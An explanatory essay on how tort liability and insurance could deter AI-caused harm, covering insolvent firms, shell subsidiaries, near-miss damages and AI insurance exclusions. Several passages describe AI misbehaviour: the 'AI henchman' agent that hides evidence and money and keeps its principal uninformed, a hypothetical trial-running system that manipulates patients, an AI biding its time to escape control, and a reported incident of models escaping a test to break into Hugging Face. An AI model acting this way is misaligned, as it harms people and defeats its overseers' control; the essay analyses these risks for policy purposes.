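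Some evidence also supports the complaint about lawyers. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission reported a median claims rate of 9% in the consumer class settlements it studied. A settlement that looks generous can still pay few victims. The judge who approved the Clearview deal noted that fees of 30 to 40% were common in long, complex cases in that part of the country, according to the National Law Review. In Anthropic's case, however, the lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million, and Martínez-Olguín awarded them about $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported that two firms she left out have appealed.

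Brian Fitzpatrick of Vanderbilt University counted every class-action settlement that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007. The 688 settlements were worth about $33 billion, and lawyers received roughly 15% of that. Most of the money came from shareholder suits, so the lawyers' share may be less typical of cases brought by bystanders.

High fees reduce what victims receive, but they don't weaken the company's incentive to take care, which depends on how much it pays in total. The greater danger to deterrence is that lawyers settle for too little. Suppose the robot company offers to end the case over the leak for $1 million, including $300,000 in fees. The lawyers may prefer that to years of unpaid work and the risk of losing, and no victim with $10 at stake has much reason to object. If the company expects such deals, the $40,000 of security saves it only $5,000 a year.

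## When the company cannot pay

Victims cannot recover more from a company than it has. Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full what a court could order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this affects safety. Its starting example is someone who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. Because this person can lose only $30,000 in a lawsuit, they treat the accident as if it did only $30,000 of damage.

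### A robot company with 4 million dollars

So far, the robot company could always pay for a $10 million injury. Suppose instead that a claimant could collect only $4 million. Without precautions, the company has a 1% chance each year of losing that $4 million, an average cost of $40,000. Precautions cut that average to $20,000. They still cost $40,000 and prevent $50,000 of expected harm, but they now save the company only $20,000, so it doesn't buy them.

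| Assets a claimant can reach | What the precautions save the company each year | Does it spend the $40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | $50,000 | Yes |
| $8 million | $40,000 | Breaks even |
| $4 million | $20,000 | No |
| $1 million | $5,000 | No |

These figures assume strict liability and a victim who always sues and wins. Care is all or nothing in this example, but Shavell's model lets the company choose any amount. In that model, a company with very few assets takes no care under strict liability. Once its assets pass a certain level, the company takes more care the more assets it has.

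Larger companies can also be unable to pay in full. A company might own $12 million of robots and owe a bank $8 million, with the robots as security for the loan. The bank collects first, which leaves $4 million for an injured pedestrian.

Higher damages don't help. A court could double the damages to $20 million to make up for victims who never sue or can't prove their case, but the company would still lose only $4 million.

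A lack of assets can also keep a company in a business that does more harm than good. Suppose the robots earn $70,000 a year before any accident costs. Even if the company took precautions, the precautions and the remaining expected injuries would cost $90,000 a year, so society would be better off without the robots. But the company takes no precautions and, because its assets are limited, expects to pay only $40,000 a year in damages, so it makes a profit of $30,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

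### Does negligence work better?

Shavell found that negligence is less vulnerable to this problem, because a careful company is not liable. Suppose the robot company has $5 million. Under strict liability, the precautions save it $25,000 a year but cost $40,000, so it skips them. Under negligence, it expects to pay $50,000 if it is careless and nothing if it is careful, so it takes the precautions.

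That advantage disappears if the court requires a causal link, as courts normally do. The careless company then pays for only half of the injuries, an expected $25,000, so negligence works no better than strict liability. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) also rejects the usual view that insolvency matters less under negligence.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, makes a different objection. Shavell's model treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, but many precautions cost money. Suppose an accident would bankrupt a company. Under strict liability, the money it spent on better brakes would otherwise have gone to the victim, so the company bears only part of their cost. Under negligence, a careful company owes no damages and keeps what it has left, so it bears the full cost. MacMinn concludes that strict liability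 produces more care than negligence when precautions cost money. For the robot company, the effect is tiny. There is a 0.5% chance that the $40,000 it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to a victim, which lowers their expected cost by $200. The effect would be larger for a company that expected frequent accidents.

### Small companies and shells

The businesses that use AI systems will often be small. A restaurant with three leased robots may own little besides its kitchen equipment. A pedestrian injured by one of the robots can also sue its developer if the software was at fault, but not if the restaurant simply overloaded the robot.

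A large company can limit what it might have to pay for harm by moving a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets. Under limited liability, a company's owners normally lose no more than they invested in it, even if an owner is another company.

Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966) concerned a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi. The company that owned the taxi had two cabs and carried the minimum $10,000 of insurance. According to the complaint, William Carlton held shares in ten such companies and ran them as a single business. New York's highest court ruled that the companies' lack of money was not enough reason to let the pedestrian reach Carlton's personal assets, but it let him try again with a better complaint. A robot operator could limit its liability in the same way by setting up a separate company for every two robots.

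Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs of this behaviour in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They compared growth in the number of small companies across American industries between 1967 and 1980, as lawsuits over slow-developing diseases became a serious threat. They measured an industry's hazard by its workers' exposure to carcinogens. The number of small companies grew faster in the hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%.

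The people at risk in the hazardous industries were mainly workers, who, like bystanders, were not the companies' customers. But the study counted companies, not injuries, and these industries may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to lawsuits.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel measured pollution directly in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up after its subsidiary. Courts in some parts of the country already followed a similar rule, so the decision changed the law only in the others. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' plants in the two groups of regions before and after the decision. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9% where parents gained protection, apparently because the plants invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more goods.

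That is a fairly modest increase, but the subsidiaries were still liable and still watched by environmental regulators. The study shows only what happened when one of several pressures weakened.

In Texas the law changed in the other direction. Small oil and gas producers sometimes went bankrupt and abandoned their wells, which can contaminate groundwater. In the early 2000s the state began requiring every producer to post a bond, a financial guarantee that would help pay for the clean-up. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, so the date had little to do with how safe the producer was. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower used this staggered start to compare producers that already had to post a bond with those that didn't yet.

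About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, according to the working-paper version of the study. They were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% carried on as before. Environmental outcomes among the small producers improved substantially, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

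Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can also drive out businesses worth keeping. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, causes an average loss of only $100,000. A company that could cover that average loss might be worth keeping, but a rule demanding $2 million in assets would exclude it. In Texas, the producers that left had poor records, which suggests that the state mostly lost companies it was better off without.

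These two studies also partly answer Ball's doubt about whether liability makes companies more careful. Pollution rose when parent companies had less to lose and fell when small producers had more to lose. In both cases the people at risk were mostly neighbours, whose business the companies didn't need.

### People who run their own models and agents

Someone who downloads a model or runs an AI agent unsupervised may have even less to lose than a small company. A person with $20,000 in savings has little more financial reason to prevent a $10 million injury than a $20,000 one. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people who have no money, but prosecutors must first identify them, and someone who carelessly launches an agent may not have committed a crime.

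Some legal scholars would treat an AI agent like an employee. Under **vicarious liability**, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The agent's principal, the person or company it works for, would similarly pay for the agent's wrongs. A loyal agent would then avoid harming strangers because its principal would have to pay for the harm.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't enough. They use the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that obeys the law only when doing so benefits its principal. Such an agent would avoid wrongs that victims could easily detect and trace, but it might commit others and hide the evidence. It could use software that obscures its identity, or withhold information from its principal so that the principal could plausibly deny knowledge. It could also move the principal's money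 out of creditors' reach.

The agent can reduce its principal's expected liability by making an injury less likely, as the law intends. But it can also reduce q or A in the company's formula, where q is the chance that the victim sues and wins and A is the assets a claimant can reach. An agent that is better than any human at hiding evidence and money could make liability less effective purely out of loyalty to its principal.

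O'Keefe prefers designing agents to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. An agent that can predict whether its principal will be liable must already be able to judge whether an action is unlawful, so the developer might as well have it refuse unlawful actions directly, which would leave the agent with nothing to gain by hiding them.

O'Keefe and colleagues would also keep liability, but they want agents to pass a test of lawfulness before anyone uses them in the most sensitive settings, especially government. They are less certain what to require of private companies. Their proposal depends on developers being able to build agents that reliably obey the law, although developers who can't do that may also struggle to build reliably loyal ones.

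Vicarious liability doesn't cover every harm, even when an agent hides nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds someone in a separate conversation. Employers usually aren't liable for wrongs so unrelated to the job. Once someone has downloaded a model, it also no longer works for its developer, so the victim may be left with a claim against the person who downloaded it, who might have only $20,000.

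### Harms bigger than the developer

The largest AI companies can pay for most of the injuries described so far. Anthropic could afford $1.5 billion for the pirated books, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 report that America's big technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI that year. Companies that large could probably find tens of billions for a judgment by building fewer data centres.

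Independent developers are less able to pay damages than one would expect from their valuations. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion and OpenAI at about twice that. Those valuations mostly reflected hopes of future profit, which would fade if a disaster turned customers or regulators against the company's models. The companies had also promised much of the cash they were raising to suppliers of computing power, who would compete with victims for whatever was left in a bankruptcy. A court could give the victims shares, as in the proposed Clearview settlement, but the shares would already have lost much of their value.

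BP was rich enough to survive the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which cost it about $65 billion. It raised some of the money by selling oilfields and other businesses unrelated to the spill. An AI developer whose main asset is the model that caused the disaster would have much less to sell.

No developer could pay for the worst harms that people fear from AI. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Even at $10 million each, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, and $380 billion would cover only 38,000 deaths.

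Ramakrishnan uses an example on this scale to argue for a negligence rule. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model carefully, with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage, or more profitably, with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so the extra $4 trillion of damage costs it nothing. It therefore chooses the more profitable release.

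Suppose the developer has $500 billion and would earn an extra $1 billion from the riskier release. Society's expected loss rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, but the developer's is $5 billion either way. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the developer for choosing the careful release. If that choice raises the developer's chance of escaping liability by more than 20 percentage points, it reduces the developer's expected loss by more than $1 billion, so the developer chooses it. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, the company's lawyers can tell executives that better safeguards might one day save the company from bankruptcy.

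The causation rule that cancelled negligence's advantage for the robot company has less effect here. The riskier release makes the disaster larger rather than more likely, so the developer's carelessness accounts for $4 trillion of the harm, which is still far more than the developer owns.

A more serious objection is that jurors might not excuse even a careful developer after a trillion-dollar disaster. Ramakrishnan accepts that the malfunction rule, which lets victims win without directly proving carelessness, would leave the developer only a small chance of escaping liability. If that chance is 5%, the careful release saves the developer $250 million, so it chooses the less careful release, which earns an extra $1 billion.

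In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, the developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. Without safety measures, the chance of catastrophe would be 2%.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
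| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, since they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer adopts only the basic measures. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive ones.

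With these numbers, this holds only for the advanced measures. They cost $40 million more than the basic ones and, if they satisfy a court, remove $50 million of expected liability. A developer that already has them faces at most another $25 million of expected liability, which is 0.5% of $5 billion. It won't spend $150 million on the comprehensive measures to avoid that, whatever the court regards as reasonable care. A regulator could require them.

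Companies already close to bankruptcy have even less reason to be careful. Suppose a developer has $1 billion and must repay $3 billion next year. If it spends the year testing its new model, it will earn $1 billion and go bankrupt. If it releases the model now, it has a 20% chance of earning $5 billion, which would leave its owners $3 billion after it repaid the debt. If the release fails, the owners are no worse off, because the company would have gone bankrupt anyway. Lawsuits could cost the owners money only if the release succeeds.

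### Paying for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Your AI Breaks It?*, proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Weil starts from strict liability and compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil fears courts would be equally narrow with AI. If a developer ran all the usual tests and a user still got the model to run a huge scam, the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

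Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that the decision to release a product was itself negligent. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

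Weil recognises that strict liability alone doesn't solve the insolvency problem. The more original part of the proposal concerns **near misses**, cases in which an AI system does limited harm but reveals a risk of something far worse. Weil's example is a system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some fall seriously ill. The company can afford to compensate them. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do far more damage. Weil would have the company compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk.

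This resembles the multiplier that Polinsky and Shavell proposed for companies that often escape liability. In Weil's version, the company escapes liability because the catastrophe would bankrupt it, so the court collects the money in smaller cases instead. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer can pay at most $5 billion towards a $200 billion catastrophe. If there were 40 near misses for every catastrophe, charging $5 billion for each near miss would total $200 billion. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive measures could then save the developer up to $800 million, enough to justify spending another $150 million.

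The result depends heavily on how common near misses are. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest that a company could insure. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably can't deter the most extreme risks.

It also assumes that whatever prevents the near misses reduces the risk of the catastrophe equally. A developer could stop the clinical-trial system from contacting patients without reducing its tendency to deceive. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the warning signs and leave most of the danger in place. Weil proposes basing the punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are correlated. Damages would be high if the usual ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduced the larger risk, and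 low if a superficial fix could prevent the smaller harm alone. Someone would have to estimate that correlation for a catastrophe that has never happened, and Weil asks AI safety researchers to develop the methods.

American courts would also have to change their approach to punitive damages, which they normally reserve for outrageous conduct. The Supreme Court lets juries consider harm that a defendant might have caused. In TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), it ruled that a jury can't punish a company for injuring people who aren't parties to the lawsuit, and nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't be.

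A developer that could lose $5 billion over one near miss would have a strong reason to hide near misses, or not to look for them. Weil's scheme therefore makes Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure more pressing. Foreign victims might also win judgments they can't collect, because the developer has few assets in their country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

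Weil and Ramakrishnan still disagree about how much to expect from lawsuits. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil rejects the subsidiary role that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law. Their views are closer on the most extreme dangers. Weil points out that an AI system with a clear understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, in which case there would be no near misses to charge developers for. If there are good reasons to expect few warnings, Weil would consider requiring official approval before developers release a model, much as drug companies need approval for new drugs.

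## What insurance adds and what it weakens

Liability insurance can both help and endanger bystanders. With insurance, a pedestrian who wins $10 million from a robot company can collect it even if the company has only $1 million. But insurance also shifts the loss away from the company, which may be the only party that could have prevented the injury. The company then has less reason to be careful, and economists call the resulting drop in care **moral hazard**.

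Which effect matters more depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the insurer covers the robot company's liability in full and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. As before, the precautions cost $40,000 a year, and the victim always sues and wins.

| | Yearly accident cost without precautions | With precautions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $10 million or more in assets | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
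| No insurance, $1 million in assets | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Insured, premium follows the company's own risk | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Insured, every company pays the same premium | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

Insurance pays victims even when the company that injured them has few assets. It also leads such a company to take precautions if the premium depends on the company's own risk. If every company pays the same premium, none has a financial reason to prevent injuries.

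In the simplest form of risk pooling, every policyholder pays the same flat premium, and the premiums together cover everyone's losses. In a pool of 100 identical robot companies, if one takes the precautions, the pool's expected losses fall by $50,000 a year and everyone's premium falls by $500. If all 100 took them, each would pay $90,000 in total instead of $100,000, but no company gains by taking them alone.

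Even a flat premium can drive out businesses that do more harm than good. A company whose robots earn $70,000 a year can't afford a $100,000 premium. But unless the law requires insurance, the company can operate without it. With $1 million in assets, it expects to lose only $10,000 a year to lawsuits, so it has little reason to pay $100,000 for cover that mostly benefits strangers.

Insurance also does nothing about harms the company would never have to pay for, as Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out in comments to a California working group on AI policy. In the camera leak example, where only 2% of the victims claimed, the premium would reflect the $2,000 a year the insurer expected to pay rather than the $100,000 of expected harm.

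Liability insurance can also be an expensive way to pay victims. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability makes companies buy cover for losses that victims have often insured already. If a robot hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's health insurance may pay the hospital bill without a lawsuit, but it gives the robot company no reason to fit better brakes.

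### How an insurer can reward care

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes several tools insurers have against moral hazard. The best known is experience rating, which bases a policyholder's premium on its own claims record. This works fairly well for car insurance because insurers see huge numbers of minor crashes.

Serious injuries are too rare for an insurer to tell careful companies from careless ones by their accident records. The robot company expects one in a century without the precautions and one in two centuries with them. About 90% of careless companies and 95% of careful ones would get through ten years without an accident. If an insurer initially thought a company was equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without an accident would raise the insurer's estimate of the chance that it was careful from 50% to 51%.

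The insurer could instead raise the premium after an accident. But taking the precautions saves the company money only if an accident would cost it at least $8 million, so the insurer would have to recover that much of a $10 million claim through later premiums. That would make the policy more like a loan. The company could also avoid the higher premiums by closing or changing insurers.

A deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, has the same problem. A $1 million deductible makes the precautions worth only $5,000 a year. The company would again need to bear $8 million, and many companies don't have that much.

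A policy limit leaves the company with any loss above a certain amount. If the insurer pays only the first $2 million of a $10 million loss, a rich company pays the other $8 million and just breaks even on the precautions. A company with $1 million can't pay the rest, so the pedestrian collects at most $3 million. Deductibles and limits need little data, but they encourage care only by returning risk to a company that may be unable to pay.

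An exclusion removes a whole type of harm from the policy. An insurer that knows which uses of a robot are dangerous can exclude only those, and the insured company may then stop using the robot in those ways. Without that knowledge, the insurer may exclude everything involving AI.

For rare and severe injuries, inspection is more promising. The insurer checks the robots and charges less if the precautions are in place. It needs evidence that the precautions halve the risk, and it has to make sure that nobody switches them off after the inspector leaves. The insurer saves $50,000 a year and must give the company a discount of at least $40,000, so the deal can benefit both only if inspections cost less than $10,000 a year.

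### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers could be better than governments at making people take care, mainly because insurers collect data on accidents for their own business and can use it to set standards, check who meets them and verify losses. In the Cato Institute's condensed version, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance. They think the law can shrink to a simple rule in areas that insurers already oversee, under which the company either always pays or never does.

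Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments have adopted many of its model codes, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fire codes protect an insured building's neighbours as well as its owner. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private inspectors for AI, sponsored CSIS's work.

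In 1959 car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Most of those tests measured how well a car protected the people inside it. The institute did not begin rating how well cars brake for pedestrians until 2019.

Sceptics agree that insurers try to limit moral hazard but doubt that they do much more. If an insurer only undoes the carelessness that its own policy caused, bystanders are no safer than they would be without insurance. Finding better precautions takes expensive research, which competing insurers can copy. An insurer can also profit from dangerous customers if it charges them enough.

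Cyber insurance was a test of these views. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would discover which security measures worked and offer discounts for them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, report that the market grew but insurers did little of either. Most insurers set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, so better security didn't lower them.

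They give several reasons. Companies hid many attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers judged security mostly by questionnaire, and a company could truthfully say it used two-step logins even if it had forgotten to turn them on for some old accounts. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor.

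An article in Tech Policy Press is more positive, crediting nervous cyber insurers with making two-step logins standard. Both accounts may be right. Insurers can spread a cheap, familiar measure that they can ask about on a form, but they have more trouble judging a complicated system.

Most AI systems are complicated, and experts don't agree on how to make them safe. In a second essay, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) make an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are public and produce plenty of data, but they expect much less from insurers of chatbots and AI agents. They also point out that an insurer can reduce its payouts by helping customers avoid liability. For example, lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might get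 hold of the record. Leaving out this information lowers q, the chance in the company's formula that a victim sues and wins, but doesn't make an accident less likely.

Both essays recommend that governments require companies to report AI incidents. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes how cyber insurance improved as incidents accumulated and regulators became more active. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives developers of the most advanced AI systems 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. If insurers need such rules before they can price AI risks, they can't replace regulators, though they may benefit from the incident reports regulators collect.

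The case for insurers is stronger where a company would otherwise take very little care, such as one that has few assets or a developer that could cause harm exceeding everything it owns. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, sees considerable potential in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* for insurers to make the most advanced AI safer, but only with help from the law. Trout suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The rules would forbid developers to rely on a pure **captive**, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the loss would then stay within the same group.

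### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

The best evidence on what happens when the law requires insurance comes from car insurance. Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927, and most other American states followed after 1970. Sixteen states also adopted no-fault rules in the early 1970s. Under these, insurers pay for injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and people can sue only if their losses are serious enough.

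*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) uses these changes to study drivers' behaviour in all 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1970 and 1998. It compares states that changed their laws with states that didn't, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Many states introduced compulsory insurance and no-fault together, so the paper leaves out certain states and years to separate the two effects.

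In the 2003 working-paper version of their study, Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 12.9%. Using the laws to isolate the effect of insurance, they estimated that each one-percentage-point drop in that share led to about 2% more road deaths.

That estimate is surprisingly large. If newly insured people make up 1% of drivers and previously caused 1% of deaths, their death rate would have to triple to raise the total by 2%. Uninsured drivers may have been more dangerous than average, in which case a smaller, but still large, increase would be enough.

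It also fits poorly with the direct comparison. A fall of 2.4 points should have raised deaths by nearly 5% wherever a compulsory law took effect, but Cohen and Dehejia found no clear change. They suggest that people who still drove without insurance became more careful because they were now breaking the law. So the study supports moral hazard as a real danger, but not the claim that compulsory insurance made the roads more dangerous overall.

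The finding on no-fault is more useful for judging liability. Deaths rose by about 6% when states limited lawsuits, which would mean 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year if applied to the whole country. But the effect was smaller and not statistically significant when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each change. Earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault increased deaths.

If the 6% is right, it is evidence that lawsuits affect behaviour, which Ball doubts. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid fatal crashes, since they could die themselves, but they seem to have become less careful when they had less to fear from a lawsuit. The staff of a company that operates robots from an office don't face that danger. However, companies and drivers respond to different pressures, and the study doesn't separate pedestrian deaths from deaths of people in cars.

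### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Many businesses already have some insurance for AI accidents without having asked for it. A general liability policy pays when the policyholder's business injures someone or damages their property, and older policies usually don't exclude AI. Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) that the industry calls this "silent AI" cover and that insurers have started to remove it, as they once removed cover for hacking from ordinary policies.

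Verisk, a company whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy wording, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

| Form | Harm it excludes | A bystander who could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation | A customer's child hurt because staff followed a chatbot's advice |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Someone whom a company's chatbot falsely calls a thief |
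| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under a separate policy for products and completed work | A passer-by hurt by a product that an engineer designed with AI |

The reach of these exclusions is uncertain. The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", and they exclude harm "arising out of" it. American courts often read that phrase broadly. The exclusions might therefore apply to an accident involving a delivery robot that takes spoken instructions through a language model, even if failed brakes caused the accident.

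An exclusion affects rich and poor companies differently. A large company that loses its cover bears the whole $10 million, so the precautions are again worth $50,000 a year to it. If a restaurant has $50,000 in assets and $1 million of insurance at a flat premium, the exclusion cuts what a pedestrian with a $10 million injury can collect from $1.05 million to $50,000. The restaurant takes no more care than before, because a claim that size would have taken all its assets even with the insurance.

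More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which also cites an April report that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file, however. AIG, one of the insurers that filed, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, a Verisk vice president didn't know how many insurers had adopted the exclusion forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer quoted in the article expected rapid adoption but said insurers might lose customers by excluding too much.

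Some insurers have written broader exclusions than Verisk's. W.R. Berkley's covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff who mentions AI in a complaint could accidentally leave the defendant without cover. Berkley wrote it for directors' and professional liability policies, which are less likely than general liability policies to pay an injured pedestrian.

CSIS reproduces a table in which the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. That figure overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one policy to cover a given harm. In the same table, general liability and product liability policies still cover bodily injury from defective AI, and employment policies cover discrimination by hiring software.

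The next dispute will probably be about AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI for the test. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for defence, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case. Some cyber policies cover the acts of a "user", which may not include an agent acting on its own. Verisk also confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for agents.

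### What AI companies can buy

New policies are replacing some of the lost cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers expressly cover some losses and now exclude others, while older policies may cover some losses without mentioning them.

Specialist policies are still small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Either limit would cover a $10 million injury to a pedestrian, if the policy included that kind of harm. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a system performs worse than agreed. This helps the business that bought the system but doesn't directly help the people the system injures.

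The new insurers also differ in how closely they inspect their customers. AIUC requires outside tests every quarter against its own safety standard. Testudo, which covers businesses that use generative AI, promised not to put customers through invasive audits, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. If customers prefer insurers that inspect them less, AI insurance may develop as Schwarcz and Wolff fear.

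Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think that worries about whether insurers will cover AI are exaggerated. Existing policies already cover some of the risk, and they expect specialist cover to grow the way cyber insurance grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their prediction is reasonable as far as compensation for victims is concerned, but it is less reassuring about safety, because cyber insurance grew without making customers much more secure.

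The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover their potential losses. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025. At $10 million per death, that would pay for 30 deaths. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not pay all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Before its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

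Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive can set money aside for victims before anything goes wrong, but the money still comes from the developer, and no outside owner would lose money by underestimating the risk.

Insurers are reluctant to offer coverage partly because one faulty model could cause many accidents at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robot companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million accident. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will pay $200 million or less in more than 99% of years. If all the robots run the same model and fail together, the average is still $100 million, but each year there is a 1% chance that the insurer owes $10 billion. It therefore needs far more capital to be able to pay its claims.

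### Copying the nuclear industry's pool

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited operators' liability and initially promised up to $500 million of government money on top of $60 million in private insurance. Congress later replaced most of that public money with payments from the industry.

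Compensation for a nuclear accident now comes in two layers. The operator of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, whoever caused the accident. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion.

Above that amount, operators owe nothing more under the existing rules. Congress has committed to reviewing the accident and doing what it considers necessary to compensate the victims fully, which could include charging the industry again. CSIS describes the federal government as backing the two private layers, but no fund exists for this purpose, so people living near the plant would depend on a later political decision for further compensation.

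The scheme guarantees bystanders a large sum and covers suppliers as well as operators, so victims don't have to find a defendant with money. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

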